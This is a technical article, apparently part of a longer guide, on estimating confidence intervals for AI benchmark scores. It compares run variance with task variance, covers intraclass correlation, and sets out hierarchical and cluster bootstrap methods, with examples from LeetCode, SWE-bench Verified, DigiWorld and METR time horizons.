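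The mistake is easy to make even in work about repeated runs. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula for the standard error. For GPT-4o on GAIA's 53 easiest questions, with 64 runs each, that formula would give 22.7% ± 1.4 pp. Their results table reports ±8.7 pp, an interval about six times as wide, which matches a calculation from the 53 task averages.

They also propose the intraclass correlation as a measure of an agent's reliability, and advise teams that replace one component of an agentic system with another to trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation rises too. The formulas above don't support that rule. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires searching several documents, GPT-4o with search scored 64% with an intraclass correlation of 0.74, and GPT-5 scored 77% with an intraclass correlation of 0.50. The lower correlation means that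 luck accounts for a larger share of the variation in GPT-5's results, which is no evidence that the 13-point gain is a fluke. The small number of questions is a much better reason for caution.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is more useful to someone who wants to know which tasks a model can solve. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) treats it as the reliability of a single run, meaning the share of the variance in single-run scores that reflects real differences. For the average of R runs, the reliability rises to R × ICC/(1 + (R − 1) × ICC). In the running example, three runs raise it from 0.75 to 0.90, so repetition improves the estimates for individual tasks much more than the estimate of the overall score.

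### Measurements on 99 programming problems

The running example's numbers are invented but close to measured ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on the 100 newest public problems in March 2026 from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They later dropped one problem because some responses were missing. Each model attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, which made 15,840 attempts on the remaining 99 problems. LeetCode's judge ran the programs, and only those it accepted counted as solutions. The temperature was 0.3 wherever the model allowed it.

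The researchers excluded two models from their medians because those models' settings were not comparable with the rest. With the detailed prompt, the median intraclass correlation for the other 14 was 0.74. It was this high because, on average, a model had the same pass-or-fail result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so repetition could average out luck only on the remaining fifth.

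They then calculated how much unlimited repetition could reduce the population variance compared with a single run. The ratio between the two variances is

1 + σ²_run/σ²_task

which they call the variance ceiling. It equals 1 divided by the intraclass correlation. Its median was 1.34. Since the width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. The six models below show the range.

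| Model | Score | Run variance | Task variance | Intraclass correlation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.011 | 0.218 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 0.042 | 0.209 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 0.039 | 0.077 | 0.66 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.59 | 1.71 |

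Repetition could shrink Gemini 3 Flash's interval by at most 23%, the highest ceiling of the 14. A high ceiling does not necessarily mean erratic results. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher ceiling than GPT-4.1 despite its smaller run variance, because it solved most of the problems every time. That left little task variance, so run variance made up a larger share of a smaller total.

Pooling all 495 answers per model gave intervals that were about half as wide as they should be for the population question (too narrow by a median factor of 2.05) and about twice as wide for the fixed-benchmark question (too wide by a factor of 1.96). For GPT-4.1, the pooled 95% interval was 8.6 pp wide from end to end, while the correct widths were 18.2 pp for the population and 4.1 pp for the 99 problems themselves. The square root of the design effect, which is 1.99 for five runs and an intraclass correlation of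 0.74, predicts the first factor well.

Zhou and colleagues state several limits. They used a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than the 0.6 to 1.0 common when sampling many answers per problem, and a higher temperature would probably increase the run variance. They tested one benchmark of single-turn Python problems that most models found either easy or impossible, and a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would have a higher ceiling. The problems were the newest available rather than a random sample, so the population they represent is loosely defined. Some programs also ran out of time, and the judge may time identical code differently on different occasions, which adds a little to the run variance. The minimal prompt hardly changed the result, with a median ceiling of 1.29, but changing the prompt does not show what effect temperature would have.

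### More runs or more tasks

If adding a task takes no resources beyond the runs on it, the best use of a fixed number of runs for the population question is one run on each of many tasks. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 runs and a task variance five times the run variance, four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10 tasks. By the same reasoning, one run on each of 400 tasks would be better still, if that many tasks exist.

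But someone has to write and check each new task, and this may cost far more than running a model on it. Zhou and colleagues include this cost. Let c_task be the cost of obtaining one task and c_run the cost of one attempt, so that a study costs N × (c_task + R × c_run). For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when the number of runs is

R* = √[(σ²_run/σ²_task) × (c_task/c_run)]

More runs are worthwhile when luck accounts for more of the variance or when a new task costs more relative to an attempt. In the running example the variance ratio is 1/3, so three runs are optimal if a new task costs as much as 27 attempts, and one run is optimal if it costs as much as three. For the LeetCode problems, five runs would be optimal if a new problem cost as much as 73 to 88 attempts, depending on how one averages over the models.

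The number of runs doesn't have to be exactly optimal. Using five runs would widen the interval by 9% compared with the optimum if problems cost a tenth of that amount, and by 1.3% if they cost ten times that amount. Real costs also vary between problems and models, so the researchers call the formula illustrative.

Most evaluators use a published benchmark and can't add tasks, so they should run all of its tasks first and spend any remaining money on repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs, mainly to measure the two variances rather than to make the score more precise. When they estimated the intraclass correlation from two or three runs on half of the problems and checked it on the other half, the average error was 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 with all five runs. The estimated ceiling was less reliable. Its average error was about 0.2, which is large because what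 matters is how far the ceiling exceeds 1, and that was only 0.34. These estimates are good enough to see whether more runs could help much, but not to plan a study precisely.

### Why a lower temperature does not help

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the role of luck, even where the model allows it. In his example, a model answers true/false questions in one token, and at temperature 1 its success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The task variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6. Compared with a single run, averaging two runs would reduce the population variance by a third, six runs by five ninths and unlimited runs by two thirds.

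At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so it now gets half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. The run variance is zero, but the task variance has risen to 1/4. A single run is exactly as imprecise as before, but repetition no longer helps because it can't reduce task variance. The lower temperature has also tripled the minimum variance that repeated runs can reach.

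Wang found a similar shift in real data from CRUXEval, a benchmark in which models predict what short programs will do. In comparisons between pairs of models, run variance was larger than task variance at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, as it did for DeepSWE-preview, so evaluators should use the temperature at which people will use the model.

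### How much repetition helps with agents

Coding agents can have a much larger run variance than the models on LeetCode. Two of the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 pp at scores near 35%. They did not calculate the variance components, but their figures allow a rough estimate if attempts are independent. The variance of a one-run score on N fixed tasks is σ²_run/N, so with 500 tasks σ²_run is about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11. The total variance of a single answer at a score of 35% is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, which leaves about 0.12 for the task variance. Repetition could remove almost half of the population variance and narrow the interval by up to 29%, about twice as much as for the median model on LeetCode.

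A standard deviation from ten runs is imprecise, as the previous section explained, but the same study's task-level results provide a check. For one of the two configurations, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, five attempts would give mixed results on about 37% of tasks. Because the chance of a mixed result depends on p(1 − p), the run variance must lie between 0.08 and 0.10, again assuming independence. This range is slightly below the first estimate and means that unlimited runs would remove 36% to 44% of the population variance.

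Wang's results suggest that it is not unusual for run variance to make up around half of the variance of a single answer. Wang grouped models of similar accuracy and found that the spread of success probabilities across questions fits a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average score. If a single model's success probabilities follow that curve, run variance is exactly half of the total.

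Repeated runs can reduce variance less for other agents. The same check on Devstral-2 with nano-agent, which scored 63.5%, gives a run variance of 0.06 to 0.07 and a possible reduction of 25% to 31%, close to the LeetCode median. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. Variation within tasks accounted for 34% of the total, so unlimited runs could remove about a third of the population variance.

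*cua-speedrun* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer's desktop and applications. Over five runs, it earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, four times on two tasks, and never on the other six. The unbiased estimators give a run variance of 0.008 and a ceiling of about 1.08, so repetition would narrow the population interval by only about 4%. Both figures are rough because they come from 50 tasks, only two of which had mixed results. Still, they show that an agent can be consistent across runs even when tasks take many steps, and that evaluators need to measure run variance for their own model and benchmark before deciding how many runs to do.

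## The hierarchical bootstrap, step by step

The formulas in the previous section apply to a plain average over independently drawn tasks. Many benchmark scores don't fit them because related tasks come in groups or because the score is more complicated than an average, such as a curve fitted to the results. The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation that draws many new datasets from the observed one and computes the score on each. Bradley Efron introduced it in 1979 in *Bootstrap Methods*.

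To learn how much the baseline's 60% depends on the choice of tasks, a researcher would ideally draw another 500 tasks from the same population, test the model on them, and repeat this thousands of times. This is impractical, so the bootstrap uses the 500 observed tasks in place of the population. Each new dataset, or replicate, consists of 500 random draws with replacement from the original tasks, so the same task can be drawn more than once. Without replacement, every replicate would contain the same 500 tasks. On average, about 37% of the original tasks don't appear in a given replicate.

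After one run, the baseline has 300 ones and 200 zeros, so each draw has a 60% chance of picking a solved task. One replicate might contain 291 solved tasks (58.2%) and the next 312 (62.4%). Over thousands of replicates, the scores have a standard deviation of about 2.2 pp, the same as the standard error from the formula. The middle 95% of the scores lie between about 55.8% and 64.2%. This range is the percentile interval, the simplest bootstrap confidence interval. For a plain average, the bootstrap only reproduces the formula's answer, but the same procedure also works for scores that have no convenient formula.

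### Resampling level by level

Suppose the data contain three runs per task, and the tasks come from several sources. Drawing single answers at random would again treat 1,500 related answers as independent. A hierarchical bootstrap avoids this by following the structure of the data from the top down. For a benchmark with S sources and R runs, it works as follows:

1. Draw S sources with replacement from the S sources in the benchmark.
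2. For each drawn source, draw tasks with replacement from that source, as many as it contains. If a source came up twice, draw its tasks separately each time.
3. For each drawn task, draw R runs with replacement from its R recorded results.
4. Compute the score of this replicate in exactly the same way as the original score.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are B scores, where B is often 1,000 or more.
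6. Sort the B scores and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

A table of four tasks is small enough to do one replicate by hand. These are the new model's results on tasks 2 to 5 of the invented software benchmark from the first section:

| Source | Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repository A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
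| Repository B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repository B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model solved 6 of 12 attempts, so its score is 50%. Step 1 draws two repositories, and suppose that both draws give repository B. Step 2 draws two tasks for each copy of B, say tasks 4 and 5 for the first copy and task 5 twice for the second. Step 3 then draws three runs for each of these four tasks:

| Repository drawn | Task drawn | Runs drawn | Results |
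|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 3, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 5 | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| B | 5 | 3, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 5 | 2, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 1 |

This replicate has 7 successes in 12 attempts, a score of 58%. It contains three copies of task 5, each with its own draw of runs, and no tasks from repository A. Another replicate could consist entirely of task 3 and score 0%. Over many replicates, the scores from this small table would have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points.

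When sources such as repositories differ in size, replicates can contain different numbers of tasks, and the average over all tasks can differ from the average of the sources' averages. Either can be a sensible score, but step 4 must use the one the paper reports.

### More replicates do not add data

The percentiles come from a random simulation, so they shift slightly each time it is repeated. In the running example, each end of a single score's interval typically moves by about 0.2 pp with 1,000 replicates and by about 0.06 pp with 10,000. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tried 100 to 2,000 replicates on simulated benchmark data and found that the interval's width hardly changed beyond 300.

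The remaining variation from random resampling matters only for borderline cases. When Zhou and colleagues compared neighbouring models in their LeetCode ranking, 12 of the 15 gaps were not significant. They repeated the analysis with 50 different random seeds, and in five of those repeats the number of non-significant gaps rose to 13.

A larger B makes the percentiles more stable, but it doesn't narrow an interval that is wide because there are few tasks. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, used 10,000 replicates for every interval in their main results. They tested a way to adapt a model by adding a fixed adjustment to its token scores. On 5,000 mathematics problems, the interval was about ±1.3 pp. On 45 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was ±13.3 pp. The adapted model's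 gain on GPQA, from 22.2% to 28.9%, amounts to three more correct answers.

### The levels decide the question

Step 3 alone, with the list of tasks held fixed, imitates running the model again on the same benchmark. It therefore addresses the fixed-benchmark question. Resampling tasks imitates choosing a new set of tasks, which is the population question. For one model in the running example with three runs, the choices give these standard errors:

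| What the bootstrap resamples | Question | Standard error it gives | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs only | These 500 tasks | 0.52 pp | 0.63 pp |
| Tasks only, keeping each task's runs together | Tasks of this kind | 2.00 pp | 2.00 pp |
| Tasks, then runs | Tasks of this kind | 2.07 pp | 2.00 pp |

Resampling only the runs underestimates the standard error because it omits the correction factor R/(R − 1) from the previous section. The estimate is √((R − 1)/R) times the corrected value, or 18% too small with three runs, and with a single run the estimated run variance is zero. The unbiased formula from that section is a better choice for the fixed-benchmark question.

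The same issue arises one level higher, with sources, and matters much more there. Suppose the 500 tasks come from ten repositories with 50 tasks each, and the task variance of 0.18 includes 0.03 from differences between repositories. The model's average score in a repository would then typically lie about 17 pp above or below its overall score. With three runs, the standard error is 1.8 pp if the ten repositories stay fixed and only the tasks within them vary. It is 5.8 pp if the repositories are themselves a sample from a larger population, because ten is a small sample.

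Each figure is right for a different claim. A company that maintains only these ten repositories can hold them fixed, because its list is complete. The same applies to a safety benchmark whose sources are all the categories of harm in a written policy. Statisticians call this a stratified bootstrap. It skips step 1, so every replicate contains each source once. A paper that claims its agent is better at fixing software in general has to resample the repositories, because they are only a sample of the software the claim covers. However, percentile intervals become unreliable with very few groups.

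### Counting the run variance twice

The table above shows 2.07 pp where the correct value is 2.00 pp, even though the bootstrap followed the structure of the data. The extra width comes from step 3. After R runs, the tasks' observed success rates have a variance of σ²_task + σ²_run/R, where the second term is noise from the runs. Resampling whole tasks already reproduces both terms, so resampling the runs within each task adds the run noise a second time.

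The size of the addition follows from the estimators in the previous section. If a task's observed share is p̂, one random draw from its recorded results has variance p̂(1 − p̂). Averaged over tasks, this comes to (R − 1)/R × σ²_run, and the mean of R draws has a variance R times smaller. Step 3 therefore adds

(R − 1)/R × σ²_run/R

to the variance per task. In the running example with three runs, this is 2/3 × 0.02 = 0.013 on top of the correct 0.20. The interval for a single model becomes about 3% too wide.

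A 3% excess is small enough to ignore, but the excess grows with the share of run variance. For a coding agent with a task variance of 0.12 and a run variance of 0.11, roughly the values estimated earlier for two agents on SWE-bench Verified, the interval from three runs would be 7% to 8% too wide. If all tasks were equally hard for a model, the two-level bootstrap would nearly double the variance with many runs, making the interval up to 41% too wide. The error always widens the interval, so it can hide a real gain but will not create a false one.

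The remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which leaves out step 3 and keeps each drawn task's runs together. In their textbook *Bootstrap Methods and Their Application* (1997), Davison and Hinkley found that, for grouped data in general, resampling groups with their contents intact imitates the true variation more closely than resampling at both levels. In *Bootstrapping clustered data* (2007), Field and Welsh found that the cluster bootstrap gives consistent variance estimates under both of the statistical models they considered, meaning that the estimates approach the true variance as the number of groups grows. When sources are the top level, the cluster bootstrap resamples only the sources, because a source's average already reflects the chance selection of its tasks.

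### How often the intervals contain the true score

Zhou and colleagues tested the variants in a simulation, where the population score is known. They created 1,000 artificial datasets of 99 tasks and five runs for each of three models. They drew the tasks' success probabilities from a distribution with the same task variance and run variance as the model's real results on LeetCode. For each dataset, they computed several 95% intervals and counted how often each contained the population score. The table gives this coverage, with the average full width of the interval in brackets.

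| Interval | Qwen-Plus | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 495 answers pooled as independent | 66.6% (8.4 pp) | 71.5% (6.8 pp) | 60.2% (8.3 pp) |
| One-level bootstrap (tasks) | 94.7% (16.9 pp) | 93.5% (12.4 pp) | 94.8% (18.3 pp) |
| Two-level bootstrap (tasks, then runs) | 95.6% (17.3 pp) | 94.9% (13.0 pp) | 95.2% (18.4 pp) |
| Fixed-benchmark formula | 34.7% (4.1 pp) | 48.4% (4.4 pp) | 11.7% (1.6 pp) |

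Pooling produced intervals that missed the population score about one time in three, and two times in five for Qwen-Turbo, when they should miss it one time in 20. Coverage in the last row is low because the fixed-benchmark formula targets the average over the 99 tasks at hand instead of the population score. Its intervals contained that average in 91.3% to 94.5% of the datasets. Resampling the runs alone has the same target, but its intervals are narrower and contained the average in 86.3% to 90.5% of the datasets.

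The coverage of the two bootstraps differs by about one point, which is weak evidence that either is better, since a coverage estimated from 1,000 datasets has a standard error of 0.7 points. The two-level version is closer to 95% for Gemini 3 Flash partly because two errors offset each other. Percentile intervals from 99 tasks are slightly too narrow, and counting the run variance twice widened them by 0.3% to 4.8%. Zhou and colleagues use the two-level version throughout their paper for this reason. With 500 tasks, the intervals are mostly no longer too narrow, but the double counting stays the same size, so the one-level version is then the better default.

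On the real LeetCode data, the two-level interval was 0.2 to 1.0 pp wider than the one-level interval for 12 of the 16 models. The two-level interval should always be wider, but for the other four models it was 0.2 to 0.4 pp narrower, which is the random variation expected with 2,000 replicates.

### From neuroscience and reinforcement learning to computer-use agents

Other fields adopted the hierarchical bootstrap before language model evaluation did. Neuroscientists often record many neurons in each of a few animals, which creates the same problem as many runs of each task. Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, simulated such recordings and showed that tests that treat every measurement as independent could give false positives more than 45% of the time at a nominal rate of 5%. The hierarchical bootstrap kept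 the false positive rate within the nominal 5%.

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, researchers used to rank methods by their average score over a set of Atari games after a few training runs on each. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues showed that such rankings were unreliable. They proposed a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the training runs within each game and keeps the list of games fixed. D'Oro and colleagues at Meta chose the title of their own paper as a homage to this one.

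D'Oro and colleagues study computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, tapping and typing. Their benchmark, DigiWorld, uses 15 Android apps that they wrote themselves, including email, banking and shopping apps. It has 387 scenarios, which are task templates such as sending a sum of money to a named person. Each scenario can appear in many configurations, which differ in the request details, the app's stored data, the visual theme and the starting screen. The benchmark has more than 3.2 million configurations in total.

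The configurations form an extra level between tasks and runs. To show why a benchmark might need this level, the researchers recorded a frontier model's successful action sequences and wrote a small script that repeats them without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, where each task always starts from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the model it copied scored 70.6%. On DigiWorld, the script scored 6.9% and the model scored 45.7%. Repeated attempts from a single starting state are therefore weak evidence of how an agent copes when the details change.

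Their score is the average of the 15 apps' success rates. To compute an interval, they resample scenarios within each app, then each feature of the configuration within each scenario, and finally the attempts. They don't resample the apps, which they chose deliberately and don't regard as a random sample. The interval applies to these 15 apps, and a claim about phone apps in general would need a wider one.

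They tested this procedure on simulated benchmarks with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three attempts at each. They took the differences between apps, scenarios and configurations from their real results. In 200 simulated experiments, the 95% intervals had the following coverage:

| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
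| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

The variance formula explains most of the pattern. In the simulation, success rates had a standard deviation of 0.25 between scenarios of the same app and only 0.05 between configurations of the same scenario. By a rough calculation, the overall score has a standard error of about 2.3 pp, nearly all of it from the choice of scenarios. Resampling only attempts gives a standard error of just 0.3 or 0.4 pp, so the resulting interval should contain the true score about a fifth of the time.

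The full procedure's 95% coverage depends on these large differences between scenarios. In another simulation in the same paper, the scenarios within an app did not differ, and the full bootstrap covered the true score in every experiment with an interval 6.1 pp wide. Resampling only attempts gave a 1.3 pp interval and 86% coverage, which suggests that a width of less than 2 pp would have been enough for 95%. The excess width comes from the same double-counting problem, made worse by the number of levels. Each scenario average and each configuration average includes random variation from the attempts, and the bootstrap counts that variation at every level. A cluster bootstrap that resampled scenarios and kept everything inside them would avoid most of the excess.

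For the real evaluation, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro in April 2026, using 20 attempts per sampled configuration and 1,000 bootstrap replicates. GPT-5.4 scored clearly lower than the other two. The intervals for Claude and Gemini overlapped broadly, and the researchers conclude that the difference between them is not statistically meaningful. That is probably right, though an interval for the difference would be a better test than overlap. Intervals for single apps were wide even with thousands of attempts.

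They also estimated how much someone who picks a model for each app could lose by relying on misleading intervals. They defined the expected regret for an app as the probability of choosing the worse model, multiplied by the true gap between the two. For the choice between Claude and Gemini, a simple interval that ignores the structure of the data led to a total expected regret of 9.8%. The hierarchical bootstrap reduced it to 6.0%, because it declared no winner on three apps where the simple interval did. However, this measure favours cautious methods. It assigns no regret when a method names no winner, even though the person still has to choose a model, so a method that never found a significant difference would have zero regret.

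### METR's time horizons

The bootstrap is most useful when a score has no simple formula for its error, as with the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which METR predicts that the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The predicted chance of solving a task that takes a human time t is

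1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In a note from March 2026, METR describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, with one to 20 tasks per family. Each model typically attempted each task eight times. METR resamples families, then tasks within families, then attempts, and refits the curve to every replicate. Tasks from large families have less weight in the fit, so METR also recalculates the weights each time. One of the main contributors to the method estimates that reproducing the whole analysis takes around 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the intervals.

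Resampling families and tasks matters here because outcomes on many tasks vary little between attempts. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. So even close to a model's limit, repeated attempts change the outcome for only a minority of tasks.

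The intervals are wide. In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR note, the contributor mentioned above wrote of having "no idea whether Claude's 'true' time horizon is 3.5h or 6.5h" and advised against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR narrowed the interval by enlarging the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 became 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but METR still calls the intervals "very wide".

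A few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon a lot. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the time horizon of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the suite's five public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which this model did unusually well. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, and the bootstrap accounts for it.

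The bootstrap can only reflect uncertainty in what it resamples. METR's procedure treats the human completion times as exact, although many of them come from one or two people or from an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, let these times vary and found that the intervals for the time horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error in the times could have a much larger effect, since an error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The estimated time for the horizon to double, which measures the speed of progress, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

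The same intervals can also be too wide for comparing runs on the same tasks. When METR moved its evaluations to new software, it ran five models on the same tasks with the old and new systems. All the new estimates fell inside the old intervals, but METR points out that these intervals overstate the variance between runs, because they also allow for a different choice of tasks. When METR compared the two systems task by task, two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, had scored significantly higher on the old one.

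These intervals come from a task suite that now has too few tasks that the strongest models fail. In May 2026, METR added a warning that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable for this reason. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

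### Disturbances that affect a whole run

A hierarchical bootstrap assumes that each level is nested within the one above. Each attempt belongs to one task, so step 3 draws runs separately for every task and treats run 1 of task 4 as unrelated to run 1 of task 5. But if the provider's servers were overloaded during run 1, scores on every task in that run may have dropped. Runs then affect scores across tasks, and statisticians call the two factors crossed.

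Suppose that in the running example such a disturbance shifts the baseline's success probability equally on all tasks of a run, with a standard deviation of 1 pp. Over three runs, this adds 1/√3 = 0.58 pp of error to the average score. The correct standard error for the fixed-benchmark question rises from 0.63 to 0.86 pp. Step 3 doesn't capture this increase, because it mixes results from different runs across the 500 tasks and the shared shifts cancel out. The population standard error rises only from 2.00 to 2.08 pp, because most of it comes from the choice of tasks. The disturbance matters more if the new model and the baseline ran at different times, because each then has its own disturbance.

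Zhou and colleagues note that changes in a provider's service would violate their assumption of independent runs. Their data don't allow a check for this, because they sent all five requests for a problem in one batch job and the run numbers don't indicate when the model produced each answer. DigiWorld also has a crossed factor, the theme. A dark theme may hinder an agent in every scenario of an app, but the bootstrap draws themes separately for each scenario.

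McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, proved that no bootstrap estimates the variance of an average exactly when the data are crossed in this way. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a practical compromise that draws tasks and whole runs independently. If the draw gives runs 2, 2 and 3, each task's results come from those runs, so a bad run affects every drawn task. In a large table, this method counts the random variation in single attempts about three times, so its intervals tend to be too wide. It also needs more than a handful of runs, because three runs allow only ten combinations.

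## Intervals when tasks share few sources or scores are near 0 or 100%

A bootstrap can only reproduce variation that the data contain. If a benchmark takes all its tasks from two code repositories, the data show very little about how much repositories differ. If a model solves a task on all three attempts, there are no failures to resample. In such cases the usual 95% intervals are too narrow, sometimes with a width of zero, and correcting them requires information from elsewhere, such as earlier evaluations or an explicit assumption.

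### Resampling two repositories

Suppose a benchmark has equally many tasks from repositories A and B, and a model solves 70% of the tasks from A and 54% of those from B, for a score of 62%. A cluster bootstrap draws two repositories with replacement, so each replicate's score is 70% (A twice), 54% (B twice) or 62% (one of each). About a quarter of the replicates are at 70% and a quarter at 54%, so the 95% interval runs from 54% to 70% however many replicates the researcher computes.

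This interval contains the population score only if one repository is easier than average and the other is harder. If repository scores fall above and below the population score equally often, that happens half the time, so the "95%" interval has about 50% coverage. With a single repository, every replicate is identical and coverage is zero.

Measurements on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories, agree closely with this reasoning. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) took the public results of 129 agents and repeatedly drew 40 tasks from a limited number of repositories. The cluster bootstrap's interval contained the agent's score on all 500 tasks in 91% of cases with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one.

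A textbook correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t-distribution to account for estimating the spread from a small sample. The multiplier is 2.26 for ten sources and 12.7 for two. In the example with repositories A and B, the standard error is 8 pp, so the corrected interval runs from −40% to 164%. This accurately reflects how little two repositories reveal about others, but the interval is useless because it includes every possible score.

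### Widening the interval with earlier results

Having few sources harms intervals more when tasks from the same source are very similar. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each template for a grade-school mathematics problem. A small mathematics model attempted the problems, and Qiu drew 1,000 samples of 100 problems from 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates, keeping the mix of difficulty levels and the number of tasks and attempts the same.

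| Templates × tasks from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary interval | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 pp | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 pp | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 pp | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 pp | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 pp wide from end to end in every row, because its formula uses only the score and the number of tasks. Its coverage starts above 95% because the true score was the average over a pool of 250 templates, and 100 templates are a large part of that pool. With ten templates, the scores of two equally good models tested on separate draws could easily differ by 10 points.

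Differences between templates account for about three quarters of the variance in success between tasks, so a second variant of a template adds little information. Qiu calculates that going from five to ten tasks on each of 20 templates would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The design effect for repeated runs applies here too, with tasks in place of runs. For V tasks per source and a correlation of ρ between the results of two tasks from the same source, it is

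1 + (V − 1) × ρ

Few sources give a poor estimate of ρ, so Qiu estimates it from other data on the same benchmark. For GSM-Symbolic, the model's results on templates made from 15 other original questions gave a ρ of 0.74. For SWE-bench Verified, the published results of ten other agents gave 0.037. The evaluator then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten GSM-Symbolic tasks from each of ten templates, this factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8, which raises the standard error from 3.4 pp to 9.4 pp, close to the true 9.2 pp.

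The wider intervals had coverage of 93% to 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic draws and 94% to 95% on SWE-bench Verified, even with a single repository. If the 500 tasks in the running example came from ten repositories of equal size with ρ = 0.037, the interval for one model's score would widen from ±4.3 to ±7.2 pp.

The same correlation can predict, before an evaluation, how much precision a cheaper selection of tasks would lose. Qiu found that the plain design effect underestimated this loss when comparing ten templates with 100. It predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.8 times as large with ten, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The prediction was too low because the 100-template draw used much of the available pool, including 30 of 40 templates at one difficulty level and 40 of 85 at another. A finite-population correction, which multiplies the variance from choosing sources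 by the share of sources left out, raised the predicted ratio to 3.5. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions from ten earlier agents came within 3% of the median ratio for the other 119 agents, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories. Predictions from three earlier agents were almost as accurate.

The method has several costs and limits:

- It assumes that ρ carries over from the earlier data. On SWE-bench Verified, ρ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 between agents, so a typical value can be wrong for a particular one. GSM-Symbolic tested only one model, and neither benchmark shows that one model's ρ is right for another.
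- It needs enough earlier data. With only six pilot questions on GSM-Symbolic, the predicted ratio was wrong by anything from −38% to +20%. The standard pilot used 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 of one evaluation, so it pays off only if the evaluator reuses ρ many times.
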